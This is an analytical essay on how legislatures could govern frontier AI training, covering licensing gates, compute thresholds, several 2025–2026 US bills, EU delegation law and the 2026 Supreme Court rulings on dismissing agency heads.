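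Opponents of a gate also worry that it concentrates power in the largest companies, because preparing an application costs roughly the same whatever the applicant's size. A licence application that took $2 million of lawyers' and engineers' time would use about 12% of the money Motif has raised, but would be a trivial expense for OpenAI. Large companies can also afford to help write the rules. The AI Now Institute, which wants stronger regulation of AI, shares the concern that the industry could overwhelm a new agency, given how much the leading firms already spend on lobbying.

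Cato's example is strong evidence against an informal gate but much weaker evidence against a formal one. Cato concedes that an established approval process has to decide on technical grounds and offers due process and congressional oversight, and it ends by asking Congress to put the regime into law. The officials in its example also used powers they already had, so a country that chooses not to create a gate may still have one whenever its government finds an old statute that fits.

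The objection that a gate favours incumbents depends on the compute threshold. A licence for every run above 10^23 FLOP would burden a start-up heavily, while one that begins at 10^26 would not affect Motif, at least for now. Having no gate does not keep the industry open either. A handful of developers each came to hold hundreds of thousands of chips while the US required no training licence. The fixed cost of a licence would add to their advantage, but most of that advantage comes from the price of compute.

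### The case for a gate

Liability makes a developer pay for harm, which fails if nobody can undo the harm or pay for it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) lists biological and chemical attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems among the dangers that concern regulators of frontier AI. Damages can't bring back people killed in an attack, and nobody can recall a model once copies of it have spread.

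Even when money can repair the harm, a company cannot pay more than it has. If a developer worth $50 billion is considering a training run with a small chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most 5% of that damage. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it about a twentieth of the financial incentive for caution that it should have. AI Now similarly argues that the largest technology firms treat fines as a routine expense, and that the FDA is effective because it can keep a product off the market altogether.

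Whether a gate is worth having depends on four quantities: the chance that a run causes a disaster (p), the cost of the disaster (H), the share of disastrous runs that officials would recognise and refuse (e), and the cost of delay and paperwork for each run (C). A gate is worthwhile if p × e × H is greater than C. For example, if H is $1 trillion, C is $100 million and officials would catch half of the disastrous runs, p has to be above 1 in 5,000. If they would catch only one in a hundred, p has to be above 1 in 100. These figures are invented, and there is no agreed value for p, but they illustrate why the size of the harm alone can't justify a gate. If officials can't tell a dangerous run from a safe one, a gate mostly produces delay.

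For a training licence, e may be low, because there is no model to test before training starts. Officials can examine only the developer's record, security, plans for stopping the run and planned compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that dangerous properties, if they arise, will probably do so during training. That is a reason to act before release, because a developer can misuse a model internally or have it stolen. A licence that requires tests at stages during the run would give officials more evidence, but also more decisions to justify.

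The other argument for a gate is that private laboratories make choices with public consequences but don't answer to voters. Their executives answer to investors, customers and, if something goes wrong, courts, but a citizen who merely objects to a risk can't question or remove them. In Bovens's terms, the laboratories are actors with no public forum to which they must explain themselves.

Laboratory executives are unelected, which is a good reason to make laboratories explain their decisions, but a disclosure law backed by a legislative committee could do that without a power to refuse training runs. A licence moves the decision to officials who are mostly unelected too, so voters gain only if those officials answer to someone. Justifying a power to refuse also requires that some harm would be too large to deal with afterwards, and that there is some way to tell which runs might cause it.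 Most laws and proposals use the amount of training compute to identify those runs.

### What a compute threshold measures

A threshold such as 10^25 FLOP appeals to people who want to limit official discretion, because no one has to decide whether a model is "dangerous". An inspector can calculate the total from how many chips a developer used, how fast they ran and for how long, and a court can repeat the calculation.

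In practice the check is weaker because the inspector usually depends on the developer for the figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on compute totals that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to verify them.

It is also unclear which compute to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, or the part of a run that engineers repeat after a crash. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for its main run, 1.5 × 10^24 to generate data and 10^24 on repeated work. If everything counts, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold. If only the main run counts, the total is 8 × 10^24, which is below it. A developer near the threshold therefore has an incentive to prefer the narrower definition.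 Regulators could settle these questions in writing, but they would have to do so again whenever training methods changed.

The deeper weakness is that compute is a proxy for ability, which is a proxy for risk. The link between compute and ability was strong for several years. Caputo explains that developers could roughly predict a model's performance from the compute and data used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Regulators could therefore use the size of a training run as an early warning. Several developments have since weakened the link.

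Fixed compute thresholds become less effective as algorithms improve. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^25 in a little over three years, and a developer can then build it without reaching a threshold that once covered it. Motif 3 is already an example, since Motif probably trained one of the best open models of 2026 without reaching the EU's threshold.

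Training after the first stage can also add a good deal of ability while adding little to a model's compute count. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to work through a problem before replying, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The much smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, the bill vetoed that month. By their account, later training took perhaps 10–20% of total compute in 2025, up from about 1%.

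Models like o1 also improve when they have more compute for each question, which a user can supply long after training ends. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing threshold regime it surveys bases duties on training compute, not on the compute used to run a finished model (inference). It also describes ways to get frontier abilities while staying below the training threshold, such as adapting a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones.

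A fixed threshold can also become too strict. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. At that rate the largest runs grow 64-fold in three years, and a threshold meant for the few most powerful models comes to cover many ordinary ones. SB 1047's sponsors tried to prevent this with an amendment that limited the bill to models whose training compute cost at least $100 million.

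Proposals for international agreements differ widely on where to limit training compute, which shows how little the science settles the number. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them. Four specify limits, and the level above which they would ban training runs ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Three of those four would also license or monitor smaller runs, starting at between 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP. Applying such a threshold requires no policy choice, but setting or changing it does, so the power to set or change it belongs in the body's mandate.

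Supporters of thresholds mostly accept that other measures are needed too, such as tests of what a model can do. The EU's AI Act already works partly in this way. Caputo notes that, besides the presumption at 10^25 FLOP, a model can qualify through evaluations or a decision by the Commission. In such a system, officials use the threshold to identify which developers to look at and the tests to inform the decision. But somebody has to choose the tests and interpret the results, which restores some of the discretion that the threshold was supposed to remove.

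Ball and Ramakrishnan would base regulation on the company rather than the model, for instance by covering companies whose yearly spending on AI research or compute passes a set amount. Auditors already check company accounts, and a developer could not escape regulation by moving its compute from pretraining to a newer method. However, this approach misses capable small companies. A spending threshold aimed at the largest laboratories would be very unlikely to cover Motif, for example.

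## Writing the body's legal mandate

A legislature must specify in law whether a developer's need for permission to train a model depends on training compute (measured in FLOP), the company's spending or an official's judgement. The law must also state who may change the threshold, on what grounds an official may stop a developer, and for how long. A vague mandate leaves more decisions to officials, whom voters can replace less easily than legislators.

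### What the statute should settle

A rough test helps divide the work between elected politicians and the agency. If two people who knew every technical fact would still disagree because they want different things, the politicians should decide the question. If more facts would settle the disagreement, the agency can decide it.

By this test, the legislature should decide the body's purpose. Suppose parliament tells the National Compute Office to "promote AI" with its 10,000 chips. The office could fund the hospitals or turn them away in favour of a chatbot company, and no tribunal could show that it had disobeyed its instructions. Suppose the law instead reserves 30% of the chips, or 3,000, for health and public-interest science. If the office has allocated only 500 to such projects when it refuses the hospitals, everyone can see that it is 2,500 short.

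A body with two purposes also needs a mandate that ranks them. Until 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. After years of criticism that the agency put promotion ahead of safety, Congress abolished it and gave regulation to a new commission. A body that must both build up a national AI industry and refuse dangerous training runs would face the same conflict.

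The law should also state whom it covers, the grounds for refusal and the penalties, because these determine whose freedom the state restricts and how severely. A standard as loose as the one in the FCC's radio hearings would leave most of the decision to the body's discretion. If the law instead listed the only permitted grounds, such as poor security against theft of the model, a refused developer could argue that none of them applied, and a tribunal could check.

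An agency is better placed than the legislature to choose tests, security standards and application forms, because these change with the technology. But some technical rules decide whom the law covers, such as rules on whether compute spent on artificial data or repeated work counts towards the threshold. For these, the legislature can settle the principle, for instance that all compute that went into the finished model counts, and leave the agency to apply it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes this as a common arrangement in American law, in which Congress supplies a general statutory definition and an agency issues a more detailed one that it can update.

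### Steering an agency through procedure

Even a careful statute leaves an agency room to drift from what lawmakers intended. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast explained in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) why politicians struggle to correct this afterwards. Reversing an agency can take a new law, which everyone with a veto must agree to. Suppose parliament wanted 30% of the chips an agency allocates to go to health, but after an election one chamber still wants 30% and the other wants 10%. If the 30% was only an informal understanding, the agency can now safely give health 12%, because the second chamber will block any bill to enforce the original share.

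Legislators can make drift harder by writing procedures in advance. If an agency has to announce its plans, publish its evidence and take comments, it can't present politicians with a finished decision, and people who stand to lose have time to complain while the agency can still change course. Legislators can also use procedures to favor certain outcomes, by choosing who has a right to be heard, what evidence the agency must consider and who carries the burden of proof. McCubbins and his co-authors called this "stacking the deck".

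The most powerful procedural rule for a training licence is probably the one that determines what happens if the office never answers. A developer that must wait for approval cannot start its run, but one that may start 60 days after giving notice unless the office objects can go ahead. Overworked officials could therefore end up blocking runs or allowing them depending on the rule, so the legislature should choose between the two openly.

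The evidence for deck-stacking is mixed. Steven Balla's 1998 study of a reform of Medicare's payments to doctors found little sign that public consultation favoured the doctors Congress had meant to help. Deck-stacking is also open to the democratic objection that rules one majority wrote to favour certain groups stay in force after voters have replaced that majority. With an expiry date, the scheme continues only if a later legislature renews it, but opponents can then end it by doing nothing.

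### How much a legislature may hand over

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and courts have concluded that Congress can't give it away. Under the intelligible-principle test, which the Supreme Court set out in 1928, Congress may let an agency make rules if the statute contains a principle to guide it. The test is easy to pass. According to a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, the Court has accepted an instruction to make rules that are "generally fair and equitable", and has struck down statutes on these grounds only twice, both times in 1935. In a 2019 dissent, Justice Gorsuch proposed that Congress should make all the relevant policy decisions and leave agencies only the details. In June 2025, however, six of the nine justices applied the old test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* and upheld a telephone subsidy scheme.

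The Court has also allowed officials to define crimes within limits. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), it upheld a law that let the attorney general temporarily ban a new drug. The attorney general had to find an imminent hazard to public safety and give notice, and the ban expired after a set period. If a statute let an official redefine "advanced" AI and made training it without permission punishable by prison, that official would hold a similar power. Similar limits would make the statute easier to defend.

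The major questions doctrine is a bigger obstacle for a gatekeeper without its own statute. Under the doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. The Supreme Court first used the name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which held that an old provision of the Clean Air Act did not let the Environmental Protection Agency move electricity generation away from coal. A statute that explicitly creates a training licence would meet the requirement, but one that lets a department "set standards for AI" probably would not let it stop training runs. Since 2024 US courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so Congress has another reason to grant each power expressly.

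EU law is stricter about agencies that the treaties do not mention. In *Meroni* (1958), an Italian steel company contested a levy on scrap metal. The High Authority, the forerunner of the European Commission, had handed the levy scheme to two private-law bodies. The Court of Justice annulled the decision against the company. It held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers that a court can check against objective criteria, but not a wide discretion that amounts to making economic policy.

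The Court applied this doctrine to a modern agency in 2014. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) can ban short selling, which is selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. The United Kingdom argued that this power gave ESMA too much discretion. The Court disagreed because the legislation set strict limits on the power. ESMA may act only against a cross-border threat to financial markets or stability, and only if national regulators have failed to deal with it. It must first consult the European Systemic Risk Board, and a ban lapses after three months unless ESMA renews it.

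Many lawyers read the judgment as a relaxation of *Meroni*, since deciding whether markets are in danger takes considerable discretion. An EU agency that could halt a training run would probably survive a legal challenge if its powers were limited like ESMA's. One free to weigh Europe's industrial interests against safety as it saw fit would come much closer to the policy-making that *Meroni* forbids. The AI Act largely avoids the problem by giving the main powers over general-purpose models to the Commission, which is an EU institution under the treaties.

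### Four American bills

Members of Congress have written four texts since September 2025 that divide these choices in very different ways. None has become law, and the three formally introduced will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

The earliest bill is S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of advanced systems would have to take part and hand over code, training data or model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) on request. According to CongressDocket, a website that summarises bills, a system counts as advanced if its training used more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP).

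Under S. 2938, a developer that doesn't cooperate could not release its model. But the bill doesn't forbid anyone to train, and it doesn't let the Energy Secretary refuse a model that does badly in the tests. The results would go to Congress, along with a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. The bill sets no deadline for testing to end, and a developer can't release its model until it has met the latest request for information. A Secretary could therefore delay a release for months without refusing it.

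The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, H.R. 10538, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would create a training licence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 FLOP or more, roughly the computation one South Korean award can supply. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell such systems. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that developers would have to file plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system publicly.

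This leaves the length of the pause to the executive. A president who wanted no more large models could leave the department's posts empty, and one who favoured the industry could fill them quickly and issue lenient rules. By contrast, a bill Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate (2026) in March would impose a moratorium on new data centres that ends only when Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. This keeps the decision with elected members but lets either chamber prolong the pause by failing to pass one.

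The permanent ban in the same act would also need interpretation. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes it as covering systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A strict official could argue that models already on sale meet this definition, while a lenient one could argue that none of them do. Since individuals face up to 20 years in prison, the choice between these readings should not be left to the official.

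The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft from June by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would not require developers to have a licence to train a model. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP and had over $50 million in revenue the year before. Federally licensed private verification organisations would audit these developers and assess their precautions, and a centre in the Department of Commerce would test models and write voluntary guidance.

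In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) connects it with that draft. The bill keeps the threshold of 10^26 FLOP and the private verifiers, but it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model on finding that it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

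The bill restricts this power in much the way that the EU restricted ESMA's. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and each renewal would need a fresh finding. To hold up a project for a year, the Secretary would have to issue both orders and then renew the final one three times. The developer could ask for a quick hearing at which the Secretary bore the burden of proof, and Congress would receive every order. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from the same week, has a weaker check, since it would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action after consulting two other officials, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), an announcement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

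The FRONTIER Act's grounds for an emergency order are broader than they look. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one of several listed ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". But a risk can be present today even if the harm is years away. Read literally, the emergency power would cover any model that might foreseeably cause such a disaster, which is most of what the rest of the bill deals with. Requiring the harm itself to be likely within a stated number of months would fix this.

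| Text | Who defines coverage | Who decides | What limits the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Congress, at more than 10^26 FLOP; any other definition needs its approval | The Energy Secretary runs compulsory tests but can't refuse a model for failing them | The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, at 10^25 FLOP; the new department's secretary can reportedly change it | The new department, through charters and approval before release | Rules that the department writes itself, with advice from an expert board |
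| Great American AI Act draft | Congress, at more than 10^26 FLOP and $50 million in revenue | Private verifiers assess developers; a federal centre tests and advises | A statutory test that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act | Congress, at more than 10^26 FLOP; an official can only raise it | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | Written finding, expiry dates, hearing, court review and reports to Congress |

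The bills also differ in who controls penalties. S. 2938 sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day and no maximum. The FRONTIER Act sets a maximum of $10 million per violation per day for ignoring an emergency order. Over a year, that comes to $3.65 billion per violation, about what a company at the threshold of the bill's top tier ($10 billion over three years) spends on AI annually. The Sanders-Casar summary also lists a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company.

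### Who may move the threshold

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date, so somebody has to be able to change it. US export controls had this problem in the 1990s, when they defined a supercomputer by how many million operations a second it could theoretically perform. Ordinary machines soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself stopped being useful, and the controls did little for several years.

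The four texts differ on who can change their definitions. Under S. 2938, the Energy Secretary could propose another definition by rule, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it. The Great American AI Act draft puts its figures in the statute's definitions, which give no official the power to change them.

It is less clear whether the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill is fixed. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the secretary's office would have total authority to define "advanced" AI, with a threshold it could adjust. Stan gives a fixed figure of 10^25 FLOP, and the sponsors' short summary mentions no power to change it. The accounts are compatible if 10^25 is a starting point that the secretary may move. If so, one unelected official could decide whether a university's model needed a charter,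 and a company that had broken no rule one year could face prosecution for similar work the next. Statutory guidance on when to move the threshold would then matter a great deal, both to voters and in court.

The FRONTIER Act lets an Under Secretary of Commerce, whom the Secretary appoints, raise the thresholds but never lower them. The principle is good, since an official can then relieve people of duties while only Congress can impose duties on new people. But the Under Secretary must also consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are mostly a reason to lower the threshold because they let developers build the same model with less compute. If a company could train a dangerous model on 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the Under Secretary would have to wait for Congress to lower the threshold.

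Other details of the clause seem not to fit its purpose either. A change could not take effect until 180 days after publication. Such a delay normally gives companies time to prepare for new duties, but a higher threshold only removes duties, so developers would stay under rules that the Under Secretary had already found unnecessary for them. The clause also refers to "subsection (l) of section 2", although section 2 has numbered paragraphs. A court would probably read this as the twelfth definition, but a developer with billions at stake would have reason to argue otherwise.

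Delay is a problem under any of these arrangements. American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, collect comments and respond to them, which can take several months to several years, and White House review often adds months. If the Under Secretary reviewed the FRONTIER Act's threshold after two years, spent a year on the rule and then waited 180 days, three and a half years would pass. If the largest training runs doubled in size every six months, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates, they would be 128 times as large by then.

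The EU's method is quicker and still leaves elected politicians a veto. The Commission can raise or lower the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP through a delegated act, a legal measure that changes non-essential parts of a law. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block the change by objecting within three months, a period either can extend by three more. The legislature gave the Commission this power for five years from August 2024, and the term can be extended. The weakness is that a change takes effect if neither body objects, and few members of parliament are likely to study a technical measure closely.

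A legislature could combine these approaches by setting a range, say from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP, and letting the agency move the threshold within it for reasons listed in the statute. A decision to raise the threshold would take effect at once. A decision to lower it would bring new developers under the law, so it would lapse after a year unless the legislature confirmed it. The agency could then react to a breakthrough in training methods without first waiting for a vote.

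### Stretching existing statutes

A government can restrict compute under older laws without a new mandate. The US Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president demand information from companies, make them put certain contracts first, and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how the Commerce Department could turn the allocation power into a partial training licence by allocating chips only to companies that met its conditions. The memorandum describes this as unlikely, because it would be an unprecedentedly aggressive use of a power that no government has used since the end of the Cold War.

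President Biden's 2023 order relied on the same act to make developers report large training runs. Opponents objected that the act concerns production, not restriction. The memorandum's author considers that argument legally weak but concedes that a permanent reporting duty was unusual, because the government had usually used the act's power to collect information for one-off industry surveys. The act also needs regular renewal, and Congress's 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025. A body whose authority rests on the act therefore depends on votes that Congress may cast for other reasons.

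Export control law gives officials a more practical way to deny access. It covers software and data as well as chips, and showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without public consultation, as it did to Nvidia in August 2022 for sales of certain chips to China and Russia. Emergency economic powers go further, letting the president prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or national. But the president must first declare an emergency over a threat from abroad, and it is unclear whether the exemption for "informational materials" covers model weights.

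Using these laws to restrict AI training in general would invite court challenges under the major questions doctrine. It might also conflict with the constitutional protection of speech, since courts in the 1990s struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software. Today's export rules mostly exempt published software for this reason. This exemption serves safety poorly, because it makes a company that sells access to a private model easier to restrict than one that releases its model publicly.

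The more serious accountability problem is that an old statute directs officials to the wrong questions. Officials who apply export law have to consider who abroad might obtain an item. They don't have to weigh how a restriction affects domestic users or research, or publish a standard for when a model is too dangerous. The 2026 controls on Anthropic's models, for example, also cut off domestic users.

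The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent such improvisation. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But the clause depends on the official's stated reason, so a government that cited foreign access to the model instead could probably still use export law and avoid the written finding, the hearing and the 90-day limit. A clause that covered every restriction on developing or releasing a frontier model, whatever the stated reason, would be harder to evade, but it would also remove powers the government uses for ordinary export enforcement.

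## Deciding who appoints, directs and dismisses the decision-makers

A mandate limits an official's choices but seldom leaves only one. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would still have to judge whether a model posed an imminent risk, and the president could dismiss the Secretary over that judgement. A board that the president could not dismiss might apply the same wording to the same model and reach a different answer. A legislature that sets up a compute gatekeeper therefore also has to decide who can appoint, direct and remove its leaders. The US Supreme Court took much of that choice away from Congress in June 2026.

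### The case for protecting officials from politicians

In *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility* (1996), the political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued that independent agencies make policy commitments more credible. One majority can't bind the next, so people who have to invest based on a government's promise don't fully trust it.

Suppose the National Compute Office offers the hospitals chips for six months, and another six months if they meet their targets. The hospitals must first spend $3 million on engineers, and the finished model would be worth $5 million to them. If they see a 10% chance that a new minister will cancel the second half, the project has an expected value of 0.9 × $5 million, or $4.5 million, so they apply. If they put the chance at 50%, the expected value is $2.5 million, so they don't apply.

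Majone later compared such officials with trustees. An ordinary agent is supposed to want what the principal wants, but a head of office who changed course whenever the minister did would make the minister's promises no more credible. This argument is stronger for commitments to particular applicants than for priorities. If voters come to prefer medical models to chatbots, the government can move future chips to medicine without breaking a promise to anyone.

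Agencies face pressure from industry as well as from politicians. Rachel Barkow, a law professor, argued in *Insulating Agencies* (2010) that lawyers pay too much attention to protecting agency heads from dismissal and too little to other defences against well-organised industries. A company can complain to Congress and the White House about a decision that goes against it, while the many people who gain slightly from that decision may not notice. Barkow would also look at where an agency gets its money, whether its leaders can move straight into the industry, and whether it can publish data that helps less organised groups.

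### The case for letting elected leaders direct them

Elena Kagan, who had worked in the Clinton White House, argued for presidential control of agencies in *Presidential Administration* (2001). The whole country elects the president, so an agency that follows the president's known priorities has a link to an election, and the public can see who is responsible for what the agency does. A president can also make agencies work together. A very large computing cluster affects electricity supply, national security and the research budget, and separate independent boards could each block it for their own reasons.

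The theory of the unitary executive turns this preference into a constitutional rule. It holds that the US Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to control everyone who exercises it. Kagan, by contrast, accepted that Congress could make agencies independent, but argued that courts should usually presume that the president could direct agencies Congress had not made independent.

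The democratic argument is stronger for broad policy than for single decisions. Americans vote for a president every four years on dozens of issues, and a president in a second term can't run again. Few voters will reward or punish a president over one refused application for chips, but a president who can dismiss the head of the office can still influence that decision. Dismissal at will also requires no explanation, so in Bovens's terms it is control rather than accountability.

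### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer protection law. Its five members serve seven-year terms, and the statute let the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Roosevelt could not fire an FTC commissioner for a reason the statute did not allow.

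On 29 June 2026 six Supreme Court justices overruled that case in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). They reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who needs subordinates to carry out the laws. Because the president answers to voters for what those subordinates do, the president must be able to remove them. They concluded that Congress can't take that power away, so the limits on dismissing FTC commissioners were unconstitutional.

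In 1935 the Court had avoided this conclusion by finding that the FTC exercised no executive power. The 2026 majority found that the agency plainly did, because it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings and sues them in federal court. More generally, the majority wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. It also quoted the article by Kagan, one of the three dissenters, to argue that independence from the president tends to increase Congress's influence over an agency.

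Justice Sotomayor, writing for the dissenters, objected that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had relied on the 1935 ruling when they created agencies, and that the Constitution leaves such trade-offs to politicians who answer for them. She also argued that the rest of an agency's design depends on protection from dismissal. Without it, a president can get around a rule that members must come from both parties by firing everyone from the other party, as happened at the FTC. Enough dismissals could leave a commission with only its chair.

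Justice Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried about the result. Congress gave independent agencies broad powers to make rules and decide disputes, perhaps because it believed that presidents could not control the agencies. Presidents now control those powers. Congress can take them back only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Recovering a power that Congress delegated by simple majority could then require two-thirds of both chambers.

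Observers disagree about how much the ruling will change. MacCarthy (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided*, thinks it wrong but expects it to change little. A commentary in Lawfare treats the FTC's recent claim that federal law overrides state AI laws as an early sign of a transformed agency. The ruling may also bring benefits. The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* (2026) welcomes the president's power to oversee these agencies' regulations, as presidents already do for ordinary departments. Anyone who wants a compute agency to have wide powers now has to accept that any future president could direct how it uses them.

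### The Federal Reserve's exception

In August 2025 Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, alleging that she might have made false statements on mortgage agreements. No president had fired a governor in the bank's 111-year history. Governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided on the same day as *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court left in place an order that kept Cook in office.

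A 5–4 majority held, on narrow grounds, that an official with a fixed term and protection from dismissal is entitled to know the evidence, to respond to it and to have a deadline for doing so. Trump's social media post saying "Cook must resign, now!!!", with a link to a news article, did not meet that standard. The majority did not decide whether the allegations would justify dismissal, and the president may try again with a proper procedure.

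The majority also upheld the protection itself, on historical grounds. Congress created the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816, and presidents controlled neither. The founders feared that even a suspicion of political interference with money would do great damage. The majority held that the modern Federal Reserve follows in that tradition.

Supporters of a compute agency could make a decent case, based on its purpose, that the same exception should apply to it. A government that controls scarce chips is tempted to favour its friends before an election, much as a government that controls money is tempted to stimulate the economy. Sotomayor made a broader version of this point when she asked why the reasons for the Federal Reserve's independence should apply only to monetary policy.

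The majority's reasoning leaves little room for that case, because it depends on a history that compute lacks. The Patent Act of 1790 created a body that granted rights over new technology, but the president could dismiss all its members, who were two cabinet secretaries and the attorney general. Congress could not solve the problem by giving the Federal Reserve authority over chips, either. In a footnote, the Supreme Court warned that it was not endorsing adding regulatory powers remote from monetary policy.

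A body that licenses training runs would almost certainly fall under *Slaughter*, since it would make rules for private companies and refuse them permission. The position of an office that only hands out public chips is less clear, because it hardly acts "against" anyone. The majority declined to define the limits of executive power, and it also left open whether judges of specialised bodies such as the Tax Court can be protected from dismissal. But its examples of chartered organisations without executive power were the Boy Scouts, a society of florists and Georgetown University. An office that spends public money under a statute doesn't look much like any of them, so Congress would be unwise to rely on such an office being exempt.

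### What Congress can still use

Without protection from dismissal, a fixed term still limits how long an official may serve but no longer guarantees a minimum time in office, as the Court explained in *Cook*. A five-year term for the head of the National Compute Office would still be useful, because the president would have to return to the Senate to reappoint the head. It would not protect a head who had refused a favoured company in the second year from being dismissed.

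Required qualifications limit the president a little more. Congress can require the head to have run a large computing facility, for example, and the Senate can reject a nominee who plainly hasn't. A president who dismisses one expert then has to nominate another. This doesn't guarantee independence, since a well-qualified person may be just as eager to please as an unqualified one.

A board's voting rules can still discourage a president from dismissing its members. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could set a quorum, meaning a minimum number of members who must be present, or require more than a bare majority for a decision. Suppose a five-member board has three members from the president's party and needs four votes to make an award. If the president fires the other two, the board can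 award nothing until the Senate confirms someone else. The president therefore has a reason to keep at least one of them.

A president may want a board that can't act. When Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, it had two members left, one fewer than it needs to decide cases. If a licensing law let developers start training after 60 days unless the board objected, a president could let every developer through by firing enough members to break the quorum. If developers had to wait for approval, the same dismissals would block every new large training run in the country. A quorum rule is safe only if the statute also specifies what happens when the board lacks a quorum, for instance by sending urgent applications to a court.

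Published criteria hold up best, because they bind whoever is in office. If the law reserves 30% of the chips for health and public-interest science, a president can replace the head of the office but can't lawfully tell the successor to ignore that share. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules that Congress sets for agencies. Criteria still leave room for judgement, so a president who can't change the 30% share can still signal which hospital should receive chips from it.

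Staff provide some continuity if the president can't fire them too. The Supreme Court held in 1886 that Congress could protect a lower-ranking officer appointed by a department head, and *Slaughter* did not address such officers. The dissenters saw little in its reasoning that would limit it to top officials. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority's language could give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees. Meanwhile, the administration has reclassified tens of thousands of posts as policy-making, which removes their ordinary protection from dismissal.

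A case about two fired immigration judges may settle part of this. In March 2026 the board that hears federal employees' appeals upheld their firing on constitutional grounds. The full Federal Circuit appeals court then agreed to hear the case, according to Federal News Network's *Fired DOJ immigration judges granted rare full-court appellate hearing* (2026). In a brief published by Senator Van Hollen's office, members of Congress argue that *Slaughter* concerned only top officials and does not control this case. Congress could reduce the risk for a compute office by having career staff score applications and publish the scores, while the head signs the awards. The staff would then exercise less executive power, and the public could see when the head overruled them.

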